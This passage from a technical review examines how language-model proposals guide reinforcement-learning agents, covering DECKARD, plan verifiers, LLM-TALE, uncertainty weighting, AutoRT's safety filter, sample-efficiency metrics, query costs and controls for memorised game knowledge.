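| Whether it needs a crafting table or furnace | 84% | 96% |
| The ingredients | 66% | 81% |
| The ingredients and their quantities | 55% | 69% |

DECKARD then alternates between two phases. In the Dream phase, it uses the graph to find items that the agent has never obtained but should be able to make next. For example, an agent that can make planks should be able to make both sticks and doors. If its target is a wooden pickaxe, DECKARD picks sticks, because only sticks are on the predicted route. In the Wake phase, the agent carries out the subgoals it has already learned and then explores until it gets the new item or runs out of time. If it succeeds, DECKARD marks the item as verified, corrects the graph to match what happened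 and begins training a policy for that subgoal.

With Codex's guesses, DECKARD learned to craft a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps. Without them, it needed 32 million, about 12 times as many. Most of the saving came from training policies only for items on the predicted route, whereas the unguided agent trained them for an average of 15 different items found in the world. Both versions started from a network trained on videos of people playing, and they ended up equally reliable.

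One of Codex's mistakes was listing glass as an item players can pick up without crafting or tools. The agent eventually crafted glass anyway, and DECKARD replaced the wrong entry with the correct recipe. Training the agent to obtain glass took the full 6 million steps allowed, more than for any other item tested, although the scarcity of sand may also have contributed.

Nottingham and colleagues also deliberately added errors to a correct graph. They inserted sand into recipes that don't use it, or deleted an ingredient or a required tool. Even with many errors, DECKARD reached the stone pickaxe sooner than it did without a language model.

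DECKARD can also recover from a missing step. If the agent has failed at every predicted next item a set number of times, DECKARD stops relying on the predictions and also explores from items it has already verified. SAMA's replanning also learns from failure, but it stores at most three failed plans, whereas DECKARD keeps every verified item.

Errors that don't cause a failure are harder to correct. If a recipe lists too many planks, the agent collects them, crafts the item and has some left over. Nottingham and colleagues often saw such surpluses. DECKARD also needs the inventory in text form, and it assumes that the same actions always have the same result. In a game with random outcomes, a correct recipe could fail several times in a row and look wrong.

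*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a more gradual record than DECKARD's verified items. The links between subgoals have weights that change with the agent's mastery of each subgoal. In the paper's tests, the language model needed background information about the game to guide the agent well.

### Checking a plan before training

If the rules of the environment are already known, a program called a verifier can check a plan against them before the agent tries it. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach. The language model proposes one step at a time. If the verifier finds a step impossible, such as walking through a closed door, the method adds the invalid step to the prompt and has the model choose again. The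 finished plan then supplies the potentials for reward shaping.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B were tested on three small grid worlds, where a plan consisted of single movements. Without the verifier, only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and grid produced a plan that reached the goal. The results table shows that 8 did so with the verifier. In the grid with a key and a door, GPT-3.5 was the only model to succeed. The others could repeat legal moves that achieved nothing until they reached the query limit, because the verifier checked only whether a step was possible, not whether it was useful.

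For three larger tasks, the models planned in subgoals instead of movements, and the verifier sometimes made the plans worse. In a household task with five subgoals, Claude Haiku's plans covered all of them without the verifier but only 47% with it. Llama 3's coverage fell from 73% to 20%. The likely reason is that the models wrote plans one step at a time with the verifier instead of all at once, which may be harder for some models. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

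Complete plans made agents learn faster in most of the tasks, especially in the grid with the key and door. They made no difference in an empty room, where the agent had little to work out. Incomplete plans helped only if they consisted of subgoals rather than movements. A plan with only one correct subgoal out of four or five still worked better than no plan. Subgoals remain useful even after the agent leaves the planned path, when a list of movements no longer applies.

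The main drawback is that the verifier needs a model of the environment's rules. A conventional planning program could often use the same model to write the plan too. Bhambri and colleagues respond that those programs work only in a narrow range of domains, and that a language model can draft an approximate set of rules from a description. However, a verifier that uses the draft would approve any plan that shares the draft's mistakes.

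### Choosing between ways of doing a step

A plan with the right steps in the right order can still fail because of how the robot carries out one of them. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Luijkx, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the method LLM-TALE. An affordance is a way to handle an object, such as gripping a box from the top or from the side.

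Before training, GPT-4o breaks a task into picking and moving steps, lists the ways of doing each step, and describes where the robot's hand should go. In one task, the robot has to put an open box in a cupboard without tilting it. GPT-4o suggests two grips and two placements, vertical and horizontal. It isn't told about the ban on tilting, which exists only in the reward.

During training, LLM-TALE chooses among these options with probability

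p(option i) ∝ exp(β Vᵢ) × cᵢ

Vᵢ is the return the agent currently expects from option i, and β controls how strongly the method favours the better option. The factor cᵢ shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the method picks option i, down to a minimum. Suppose β is 5, the side grip has a value of 0.6 and the top grip 0.2. If the factors are equal, the method picks the side grip 88% of the time. Once it has picked the side grip more often, the factors might be 0.3 for the side and 0.6 for the top, and it then picks the side grip 79% of the time. The agent therefore still practises the top grip sometimes, in case its estimated value is too low.

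A simple controller moves the hand in a straight line towards the chosen position. The agent learns a correction that LLM-TALE adds to each movement, so the agent can steer around an obstacle missing from GPT-4o's plan.

In the cupboard task, the agent learned after about 50,000 steps that it was best to grip the box by the side and place it vertically, because gripping the top made it hard to place the box without spilling. The researchers tested LLM-TALE on six simulated tasks, with three runs each. On three of the tasks, they also compared it with methods that used rewards written by a language model and with a method that learned from 25 demonstrations. LLM-TALE usually needed less experience than either, but on peg insertion the version using the PPO algorithm lagged behind. Ma's thesis on an earlier version, *Language-Guided Semantic Affordance Exploration for Efficient Reinforcement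 Learning*, found that version about as efficient as learning from 100 demonstrations. In the thesis, the PPO version had not mastered peg insertion after 2 million steps.

The researchers then ran the cupboard policy on a real robot without further training. It succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts (93.3%). The controller that followed GPT-4o's plan directly failed all 15 because it hit the cupboard. The plan failed because its paths were straight, so the comparison shows the value of the learned corrections but provides little evidence about the value of choosing between grips. The simulated tests don't separate the two either, because none of them removed the choice while keeping the corrections.

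LLM-TALE can choose only from the options that GPT-4o lists. If GPT-4o omitted the side grip, the agent would be unlikely to find it, because it can only make small corrections to the top grip. The method also needs the exact position of each object, and so far it handles only simple shapes such as boxes and drawer handles.

### Trusting the model less when it is unsure

The corrections so far compare a proposal with the environment. The language model's own uncertainty is a signal that is easier to obtain. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide how much control to give the model. The paper's method, ULPS, guides actions instead of goals, but the same weighting could apply to goals.

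At each step, ULPS runs the language model eight times with a random part of its network switched off. It averages the eight predictions and measures how spread out the average is over the possible actions. On a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (no preference), this is the uncertainty H. The agent then draws its action from a mixture:

P = (1 − H) × P_model + H × P_agent

If H is 0.25, and the model gives "move forward" a probability of 0.8 while the agent gives it 0.2, then the mixture gives it 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

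The test was a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 training episodes that succeeded.

| Method | 4 × 4 grid | 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by uncertainty | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Language model without the uncertainty estimate | 94.0% | 72.3% |
| Control passes from model to agent at a steady rate | 74.9% | 0.1% |
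| No language model | 5.9% | 0% |

These large differences reveal little about learning from a commonsense prior. The language model was BERT, a small model from 2018, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 21,500 examples from a program that computes the shortest route. It matched that program's choice 99% of the time. Since 999 of the 1,000 episodes on the small grid succeeded, the guide must have been solving the task almost from the start, leaving the agent little to learn. The third row is puzzling because a method that starts with the language model in full control should succeed in many of its early episodes, yet it succeeded in only one of 1,000 on the larger grid. Every figure comes from a single random seed.

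A language model's uncertainty doesn't reveal the mistakes it makes confidently. A model trained on many texts in which keys open doors will be confident that they do, even in a game where they don't. The agent's own uncertainty isn't always a good reason to ask for advice either. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent in an unfamiliar state needs no advice if every plausible estimate favours the same action, whereas in a familiar state a small change in its estimates might reverse a crucial decision. The paper therefore proposes estimating, before each query, whether the answer is likely to change what the agent does.

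### Letting the guidance fade

Another approach reduces the model's influence as the agent improves. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) keeps a graph of subgoals and short stretches of behaviour, some from a language model and some from the agent's best episodes. It queries the model during training only when the graph has given no useful guidance for several episodes. It discards suggestions that the model gives a low probability or that change when the model answers the same prompt several times. Nourzad and Joe-Wong acknowledge that some confident errors still get through.

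The graph affects training through the advantage A, an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's average choice. MIRA replaces it with

A′ = ηA + ξU

U measures how closely the action matches a useful entry in the graph. Over training, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0.

Suppose the graph recommends a useless detour, so that U = 0.5 for a step along it. Early on, the agent has almost no information about the step, and A might be 0.01. With η = 0.8 and ξ = 0.3, A′ is 0.158, and the agent becomes more likely to take the detour. Later it has learned that the detour wastes time, and A is −0.2. With η = 1 and ξ = 0.01, A′ is −0.195, so training now discourages the step. (These values are invented.)

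MIRA learned from less experience than standard reinforcement learning and reached about the same final performance as methods that query a language model constantly. *PriorZero* (2026) reports that in text adventure games, a fixed language model used without fading or any other adjustment gave useful guidance early in training, but its advice later stopped suiting the agent, whose progress stalled. *PriorZero*'s full method instead keeps training the language model.

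Fading out the language model's guidance limits how long a wrong proposal can do harm, but it doesn't identify which proposals are wrong, so good ones fade too. The agent also can't recover the experience it spent following wrong proposals. If the guidance disappears before the agent has found its first reward, the agent is left with the original exploration problem.

### Goals that are possible but unwanted

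All these methods test only whether a proposal works, so a harmful goal can pass. SayCan would give a high success estimate to knocking a glass off a table, and DECKARD would mark it as verified after the first attempt. If the agent is then rewarded for it, training makes the behaviour more reliable. Screening for harm therefore has to happen before a goal enters training and use a standard that comes from people.

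Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe such a screen for robots in Google's offices. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four buildings, usually with one person supervising three to five of them. The purpose was to collect varied data for training robots. AutoRT chooses each task as follows:

1. A robot drives to a spot with objects on it, and a vision-language model describes the scene.
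2. A language model reads the description and a list of rules, then proposes tasks.
3. A second query checks each task against the same rules. It either assigns the task to a way of controlling the robot, such as remote control by a person, or rejects it with a reason.
4. AutoRT picks one of the accepted tasks at random.

The researchers call the rules a robot constitution. Some adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, starting with the rule against harming people. Others require the robot to avoid people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. A third group covers the robot's physical limits, such as having only one arm.

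To test the filter, the researchers labelled 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes by hand.

| | Filter accepted | Filter rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable tasks | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unsuitable tasks | 14 | 17 | 31 |

The filter missed 14 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, or 45%. It also rejected 28 acceptable ones, so most of its rejections were mistakes. Filtering raised the share of acceptable tasks only from 88% to 93%. "Unsuitable" covers both unsafe and infeasible tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 14 were dangerous. All 14 were tasks for remote control, where the language model was prompted for especially varied suggestions. The human operators refused to carry them out, but a robot acting alone would have had no such protection.

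A second test used five scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. The researchers varied the prompt that proposed the tasks and the prompt that filtered them. Each cell shows the share of remaining tasks that were safe.

| Filter | Prompt asks for unsafe tasks | Prompt has no rules | Prompt includes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 18% | 70% |
| Without the rules | 26% | 15% | 67% |
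| With the rules | 87% | 57% | 83% |

The filter was useless without the rules, so the language model's general sense of what is appropriate was not enough. With the rules, the filter caught 94% of the unsafe tasks when the first prompt had asked for unsafe tasks, but only 67% when the rules were in the first prompt as well as the filter. In that second case, 5 of the 30 accepted tasks were still unsafe. The unsafe tasks that remain when the first prompt includes the rules are the less obvious ones, and the filter tends to miss them too. Two checks therefore give less protection than their separate success rates suggest.

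The language model in the filter dates from before 2024, and a current one would probably follow the rules better. But the filter works from a description of the scene, so even a better model couldn't reject a task because of a knife that the description leaves out. Ahn and colleagues also note that a prompt never guarantees that the model will follow the rules, and they kept human supervisors and conventional safety controls on the robots.

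Bias is harder to filter out because each goal may be harmless by itself. If a model always proposes tasks suited to one kind of home, every task can pass the rules while the agent learns nothing useful for other homes. Detecting this requires comparing whole lists of goals, such as those proposed for two scenes that differ only in whose kitchen is shown. AutoRT's tests measured safety and feasibility but not bias. SayCan's developers expect their method to inherit whatever biases the language model has.

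An approved goal can also lead to harmful behaviour. An agent told to clear a table might sweep the dishes onto the floor, but nothing in the words "clear the table" would lead a filter to reject the goal. Preventing such behaviour requires limits on how the agent acts, such as the penalties for collisions and tilting in LLM-TALE's cupboard task.

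## What the sample-efficiency figures measure

Sample efficiency is how little interaction with the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. A claim such as "ten times fewer steps" therefore depends on which performance level the researchers chose, what they counted as interaction, and what the agent had already learned or been given before they started counting.

### Three measures that can disagree

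Researchers plot an agent's score against the number of steps it has taken, then summarise the curve in one of three ways:

- Steps to a threshold: how long the agent takes to reach a chosen score.
- Score at a fixed budget: how well it does after a set number of steps.
- Area under the curve: its average score over the whole of training.

Suppose two agents start at zero and have these success rates. The numbers are invented.

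| Steps | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a language model's goals | 40% | 55% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Without them | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

With linear interpolation between the points, the second agent needs four times as many steps as the first to reach 20% (200,000 against 50,000), but only 1.65 times as many to reach 50%. Both reach 60% after the same number of steps, and the first never reaches 70%. The first agent leads by 35 percentage points at 200,000 steps and trails by 30 at 500,000.

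The first agent has the larger area under its curve over 500,000 steps, averaging 49% against the second agent's 41%. If each agent's performance then stays constant until a million steps, the averages become 54.5% and 65.5%, putting the second agent ahead. Learning curves also crossed in Qi and colleagues' tests, where agents that strictly followed a language model's choice of actions were ahead after 5 million steps and behind after 10 million.

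### What a count of steps leaves out

Most of the methods in this report get some help that the horizontal axis of a learning curve doesn't show:

- Queries to the language model, which cost time and money but no steps.
- Earlier training, such as DECKARD's on videos of people playing.
- Resets, such as the games SAMA replayed in order to replan.
- Written knowledge, such as manuals, recipes and maps. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues report 30 to 200 times fewer steps, but their language model saw a map of the whole level.
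- Text descriptions. Simulators supply them almost for free, but a real robot needs a captioner that somebody has to build.
- Simplified actions. "Go to drawer 1" is one step in the text version of ALFWorld and hundreds of small movements for a robot.

Computation can also replace some experience. In *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning*, Pouplin, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) trained an agent, TEDUO, on 800,000 recorded steps from BabyAI grid worlds. A language model labels which recorded states satisfy which goals, and small networks learn to imitate its labels, which reduces the number of queries to the language model. Reinforcement learning then finds good actions for each goal, and the researchers fine-tune Llama 3 8B on the results. When they raised the number of training goals from 266 to 534, success on new goals rose from 33% to 45%. Fine-tuning took about 2.7 times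 as much computation, but a count of steps doesn't show this increase because the recorded data stayed the same.

### What the queries cost

Suppose a run lasts 5 million steps, each query uses 400 tokens (word fragments) and adds a wait of 0.02 seconds, and a million tokens cost $1. Du and colleagues measured that waiting time for ELLM, but the other figures are invented.

| When the method queries the model | Queries | Waiting time | Price |
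|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 5,000,000 | 27.8 hours | $2,000 |
| Only for new descriptions (2% of steps), storing the answers | 100,000 | 33 minutes | $40 |
| Once, before training | 500 | 10 seconds | $0.20 |

Du and colleagues' agents ran at roughly 100,000 steps an hour, or 0.036 seconds per step. Querying the language model at every step raises this to 0.056 seconds, so the guided agent has to learn in at most 64% of the steps an unguided agent needs to finish sooner. With a faster simulator, it has to save a larger share of the steps. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, PPO without a language model ran 150 times as many steps per second as ELLM.

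Storing the language model's answers for reuse, or caching, avoids most queries when descriptions repeat. Du and colleagues reused their cache from run to run, and by the end of the project they made almost no new queries. The number of queries attributed to a run therefore depends on whether one includes the earlier runs that filled the cache. Caching saves few queries when descriptions include a long history, because few histories occur twice. Generating everything before training requires the fewest queries. A fixed list of goals can't respond to the agent's situation, but a program that picks goals can.

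### Where a cut of over 90% comes from

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract needing over 90% fewer samples. This figure is for learning from recorded data, and it concerns actions rather than goals.

At each step, the open model Qwen-1.5 reads the situation and the permitted actions and makes five suggestions. A simple rule matches each one to an action. The agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action and chooses among the suggestions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). If α is 0.1 and two suggestions have values of 0.6 and 0.5, it picks the first about 2.7 times as often. As the number of suggestions grows, the choice approaches

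p(a | s) ∝ p_model(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/α)

This is a prior in the strict Bayesian sense, multiplied by evidence from experience. The agent also considers only suggested actions when it updates its values, so errors in its estimates for other actions can't affect the update.

The 90% figure comes from one task in a text version of Overcooked, where the agent must chop a tomato and a lettuce and deliver a salad. Yan and colleagues trained agents on recorded datasets of different sizes. CQL is a standard algorithm for learning from recorded data.

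| Recorded steps | CQL | CQL with the model's suggestions | Imitating the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,186 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.57 |
| 3,892 | 0.32 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| 7,571 | 0.32 | not reported | 0.78 |
| 11,939 | 0.32 | not reported | 0.53 |
| 23,869 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.74 |

An agent that scores 0.32 has learned to chop the ingredients but not to deliver the salad. CQL alone failed with 11,939 steps and succeeded with 23,869. With the suggestions, it usually succeeded after 1,186, so it needed between 90% and 95% fewer steps at this threshold.

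At a threshold of 1.3, the table shows no saving. Both versions reached that threshold only with the largest dataset, though the version with suggestions might have reached it with one of the two sizes that have no reported result. The datasets CQL trained on also differ in quality, as the share of examples that the researchers class as good falls from 48% in the smallest to 30% in the largest.

The suggestions also helped when agents gathered their own experience. In ALFWorld, where an agent can have up to 50 available actions, ordinary learning made very little progress. On the frozen lake, the agent with suggestions needed less experience to learn than the others, but the text told it where each move would lead and whether that cell was safe. SAMA's agents did not have this information on their lake.

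The researchers also measured the number of queries and the training time on a simpler Overcooked task. Querying the language model at every step took 2,933 queries and 31 minutes of training. With caching, training took 434 queries and 14 minutes, and the agent did better, probably because the model's suggestions for a given state no longer changed between visits.

### Paying once for many tasks

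A language model's knowledge costs less per task if several tasks can share it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, compare three ways of extracting general knowledge about an environment once and reusing it. GPT-4 reads descriptions of recorded play without being told the later task, and its answers supply the potential for potential-based shaping:

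- Code. GPT-4 writes a function that scores situations, then revises it over 20 rounds after seeing the scores it gives.
- Preferences. GPT-4 picks the better of two five-step excerpts, and a network learns a potential that agrees with its choices.
- Goals. GPT-4 suggests goals for recorded excerpts. In training, the method looks up the three excerpts most similar to the agent's recent history. The potential is the highest similarity between the agent's present state and any of the goals stored with them.

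The table shows typical costs. The training times come from one task, walking to a red ball in a large grid.

| Source of extra reward | Queries | Price with GPT-4 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50 | $18 | 6.6 hours |
| Preferences | 2,000 | $90 | 6.7 hours |
| Goals | 500 | $54 | 25.4 hours |
| Novelty (RND) | 0 | $0 | 13.2 hours |

The goal version was the slowest because it has to turn text into vectors throughout training. All three versions generally learned in fewer steps than the novelty methods, but a ranking by steps doesn't show that the goal version took four times as many hours as the code version.

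The knowledge carried over to some new tasks. The recordings came from tasks that never had a key or a purple object as the target, yet agents learned faster when they had to find one. They also learned to visit two objects in sequence, which agents using the novelty methods barely learned to do. The code version was less stable on some of these tasks, and its performance fell the most when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4. Llama 2 7B could not write usable code, but its preferences and goals worked only slightly worse than those from the GPT models.

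The learning curves exclude the steps used to make the recordings. Zhang and colleagues trained a novelty-seeking agent for 5 million steps and saved 50 episodes after every 500,000. When they compared grids of different sizes, they measured the score after 2 million steps, so making the recordings took two and a half times as many steps as training on one of those tasks. If the knowledge saved 500,000 steps per task, it would take ten tasks to make up for the preparation. Recordings of random play would take far fewer steps to make, and they worked well enough in the grid world. In Crafter, random play may seldom get far enough to show GPT-4 anything useful about making a pickaxe.

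### ProDVI: a head start from inaccurate programs

*ProDVI* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to prepare the agent's value network, which estimates returns. GPT-5.5 reads a description of a simulated robot, including the masses and sizes of its parts, and writes a program that predicts how the robot's state changes after each action. The program produces 7 million artificial transitions from random inputs. The network learns to predict them, and the researchers then average its weights with fresh random ones, because a network trained too long on one dataset can learn poorly from another.

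The table shows the average score on five walking and running tasks over five runs. A score of 1 is what a standard algorithm reaches after a million steps.

| Real steps | Without ProDVI | With ProDVI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1.05 | 1.33 | +27% |
| 500,000 | 1.45 | 1.64 | +13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.78 | 1.85 | +4% |

The gain from ProDVI is large early in training and uncertain at the end, where the confidence intervals overlap. If its score rises linearly between measurements, the agent without ProDVI needs about 790,000 steps to reach the score that the agent with ProDVI reaches in 500,000.

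The researchers used these same five tasks to choose the number of artificial transitions and the weight averaging. On seven tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, which they did not use for that choice, the gain was 10% after 250,000 steps and 3% after 500,000. The first program may also have scored well by luck. Two more programs from GPT-5.5 scored 1.19 and 1.24 after 250,000 steps, so the average gain over the three is about 19%.

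The preparation uses no real steps, but it requires computation. Five passes through 7 million transitions in batches of 256 take about 137,000 network updates. In ordinary training, the agent makes about one update per step, so this is more than half the number of updates it makes in the first 250,000 steps.

The programs were very inaccurate. For one robot, the typical error was about eight times the true value, and for the humanoid it was far larger. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network still learned something useful about the problem's structure. They found that after the same number of updates, the prepared network usually predicted real transitions slightly better than a fresh one. But they report no test with a meaningless program, such as one that connects the robot's joints at random. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the language model's knowledge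 of physics, because practice on any orderly data might have helped.

### Controls for common sense

A language model adds more to an experiment than a commonsense prior, so researchers use several controls to isolate the prior's effect.

If only the guided agent can read descriptions of the scene, its lead may come from the descriptions. Du and colleagues therefore gave the same captions to every method in Crafter. All of them did better with captions, so comparing ELLM with agents that saw only the screen would have exaggerated its lead.

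Replacing the language model's goals with random or shuffled ones tests whether any extra goals would have worked as well, but only if the replacements are uninformative. The "random goals" that Liu and colleagues tested with DLLM still suited the game, so the comparison measures the benefit of fitting goals to the situation, not of common sense.

Comparing the language model's subgoals with human-written ones shows whether the model adds anything that a person couldn't have supplied in an afternoon. An oracle, which always gives the correct goals, sets an upper limit on how much better proposals can help. If an agent learns slowly even with an oracle, better proposals won't make it learn quickly.

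Finally, tests in unfamiliar environments measure whether the knowledge transfers. TEDUO succeeded in 65% of attempts with its training goals and grids, and in 45% with new ones. A network trained on the same policies but without a pretrained language model fell from 69% to 16%. Some of that gap comes from understanding language, because GPT-4 had reworded the test instructions. In a smaller test, agents trained to pick up a box in one kind of grid and open a door in another did both in a third kind 60% of the time. Agents trained on only one of the two tasks never succeeded, so the first group had combined skills instead of repeating memorised routes.

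The table lists the controls in the main studies, with one result from each.

| Method or study | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ELLM | Same captions for all methods, nonsense goals, oracle | About 6 achievements, against fewer than 3 with nonsense goals allowed and 9 with the oracle |
| DLLM | Goals that ignore the agent's situation | Score of 19.2, against 26.4 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Shuffled graph | 44% success on one target with the real graphs and 2% with learning progress alone; shuffling kept some of the benefit |
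| SAMA | Some subgoals replaced by random ones | Worse as the random share rose |
| Words as Beacons | Oracle subgoals | In the large key corridor, agents struggled even with perfect positions |
| LgTS | Correct graph | 3.98 million steps, against 2.67 million with the correct graph |
| LEACL | Curriculum by experts | 60.6% on the stove task, against 79.7% for the experts' version |
| DECKARD | No guesses, and a graph with added errors | 2.6 million steps, against 32 million without guesses |
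| STO-RL | Same algorithm without subgoals | 68% in one maze, against 24% |
| Yan and colleagues | Language model used only to encode the text | Faster than plain BERT encoding, but slower than suggestions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Target objects and colours absent from the recorded tasks | Faster learning than with novelty rewards |
| ProDVI | Three separately written programs | 1.33, 1.19 and 1.24, against 1.05 without a program |
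| TEDUO | New goals in new grids | 45%, against 16% without a pretrained language model |

The controls test different things, so the results can't be ranked against each other. Only a few studies replaced the model's knowledge with meaningless content of the same form, which is the most direct test of whether that knowledge matters.

### Common sense or a remembered rulebook

Even perfect controls of this kind would not show whether a language model that suggests the right next step is reasoning from everyday knowledge or repeating a guide. Most of the environments are published games and simulators, so the model may have seen text about them in training. Crafter's rules, for example, have been public since 2021 and imitate those of Minecraft, about which people have written many guides.

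A model's suggestions about trees can help distinguish common sense from memory of the game. Felling a real tree takes an axe or a saw, but in Minecraft and Crafter the player collects wood with bare hands and uses it to make the first tools. A model that relied on common sense alone would suggest finding an axe first, while one that remembered the game would suggest chopping the tree right away. ELLM's main prompt can't be used for this test because its first sample scene shows a player with no tools and lists "chop tree" as a good suggestion. The second prompt omits that example but tells the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft. Codex's recall was incomplete in any case, since it never suggested the wooden pickaxe, which any guide to the game would mention.

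Changing the goals only slightly reduces the advantage a model gets from its training text. Pappalardo and colleagues wrote their own goals for Craftax instead of using the game's list of achievements, and their prompt told the model to rely on each goal's description and ignore its label. A model couldn't have memorised an answer for those exact goals, but it could still have learned how the game works from its training text, and the prompt supplied the recipes anyway. Similarly, the new objects and colours in Zhang and colleagues' tests were missing from the recorded play but present in the language model's training text.

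Renaming everything, as some planning tests did, goes too far because it stops the model from using everyday knowledge as well as its memory of the game. A better test would use an unpublished game with ordinary words and rules that make everyday sense, such as having to dry wet wood before burning it, so that the model could rely on common sense but not recall. A second version could keep the words but make the rules arbitrary, to measure how much the prior harms learning when it is wrong.

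For an agent that only has to play Minecraft, a recipe recalled from the language model's training data saves as many steps as an inferred one. The distinction matters when someone uses the result to predict how much experience a language model would save in a new factory or unfamiliar software, where the training data may contain no guide.
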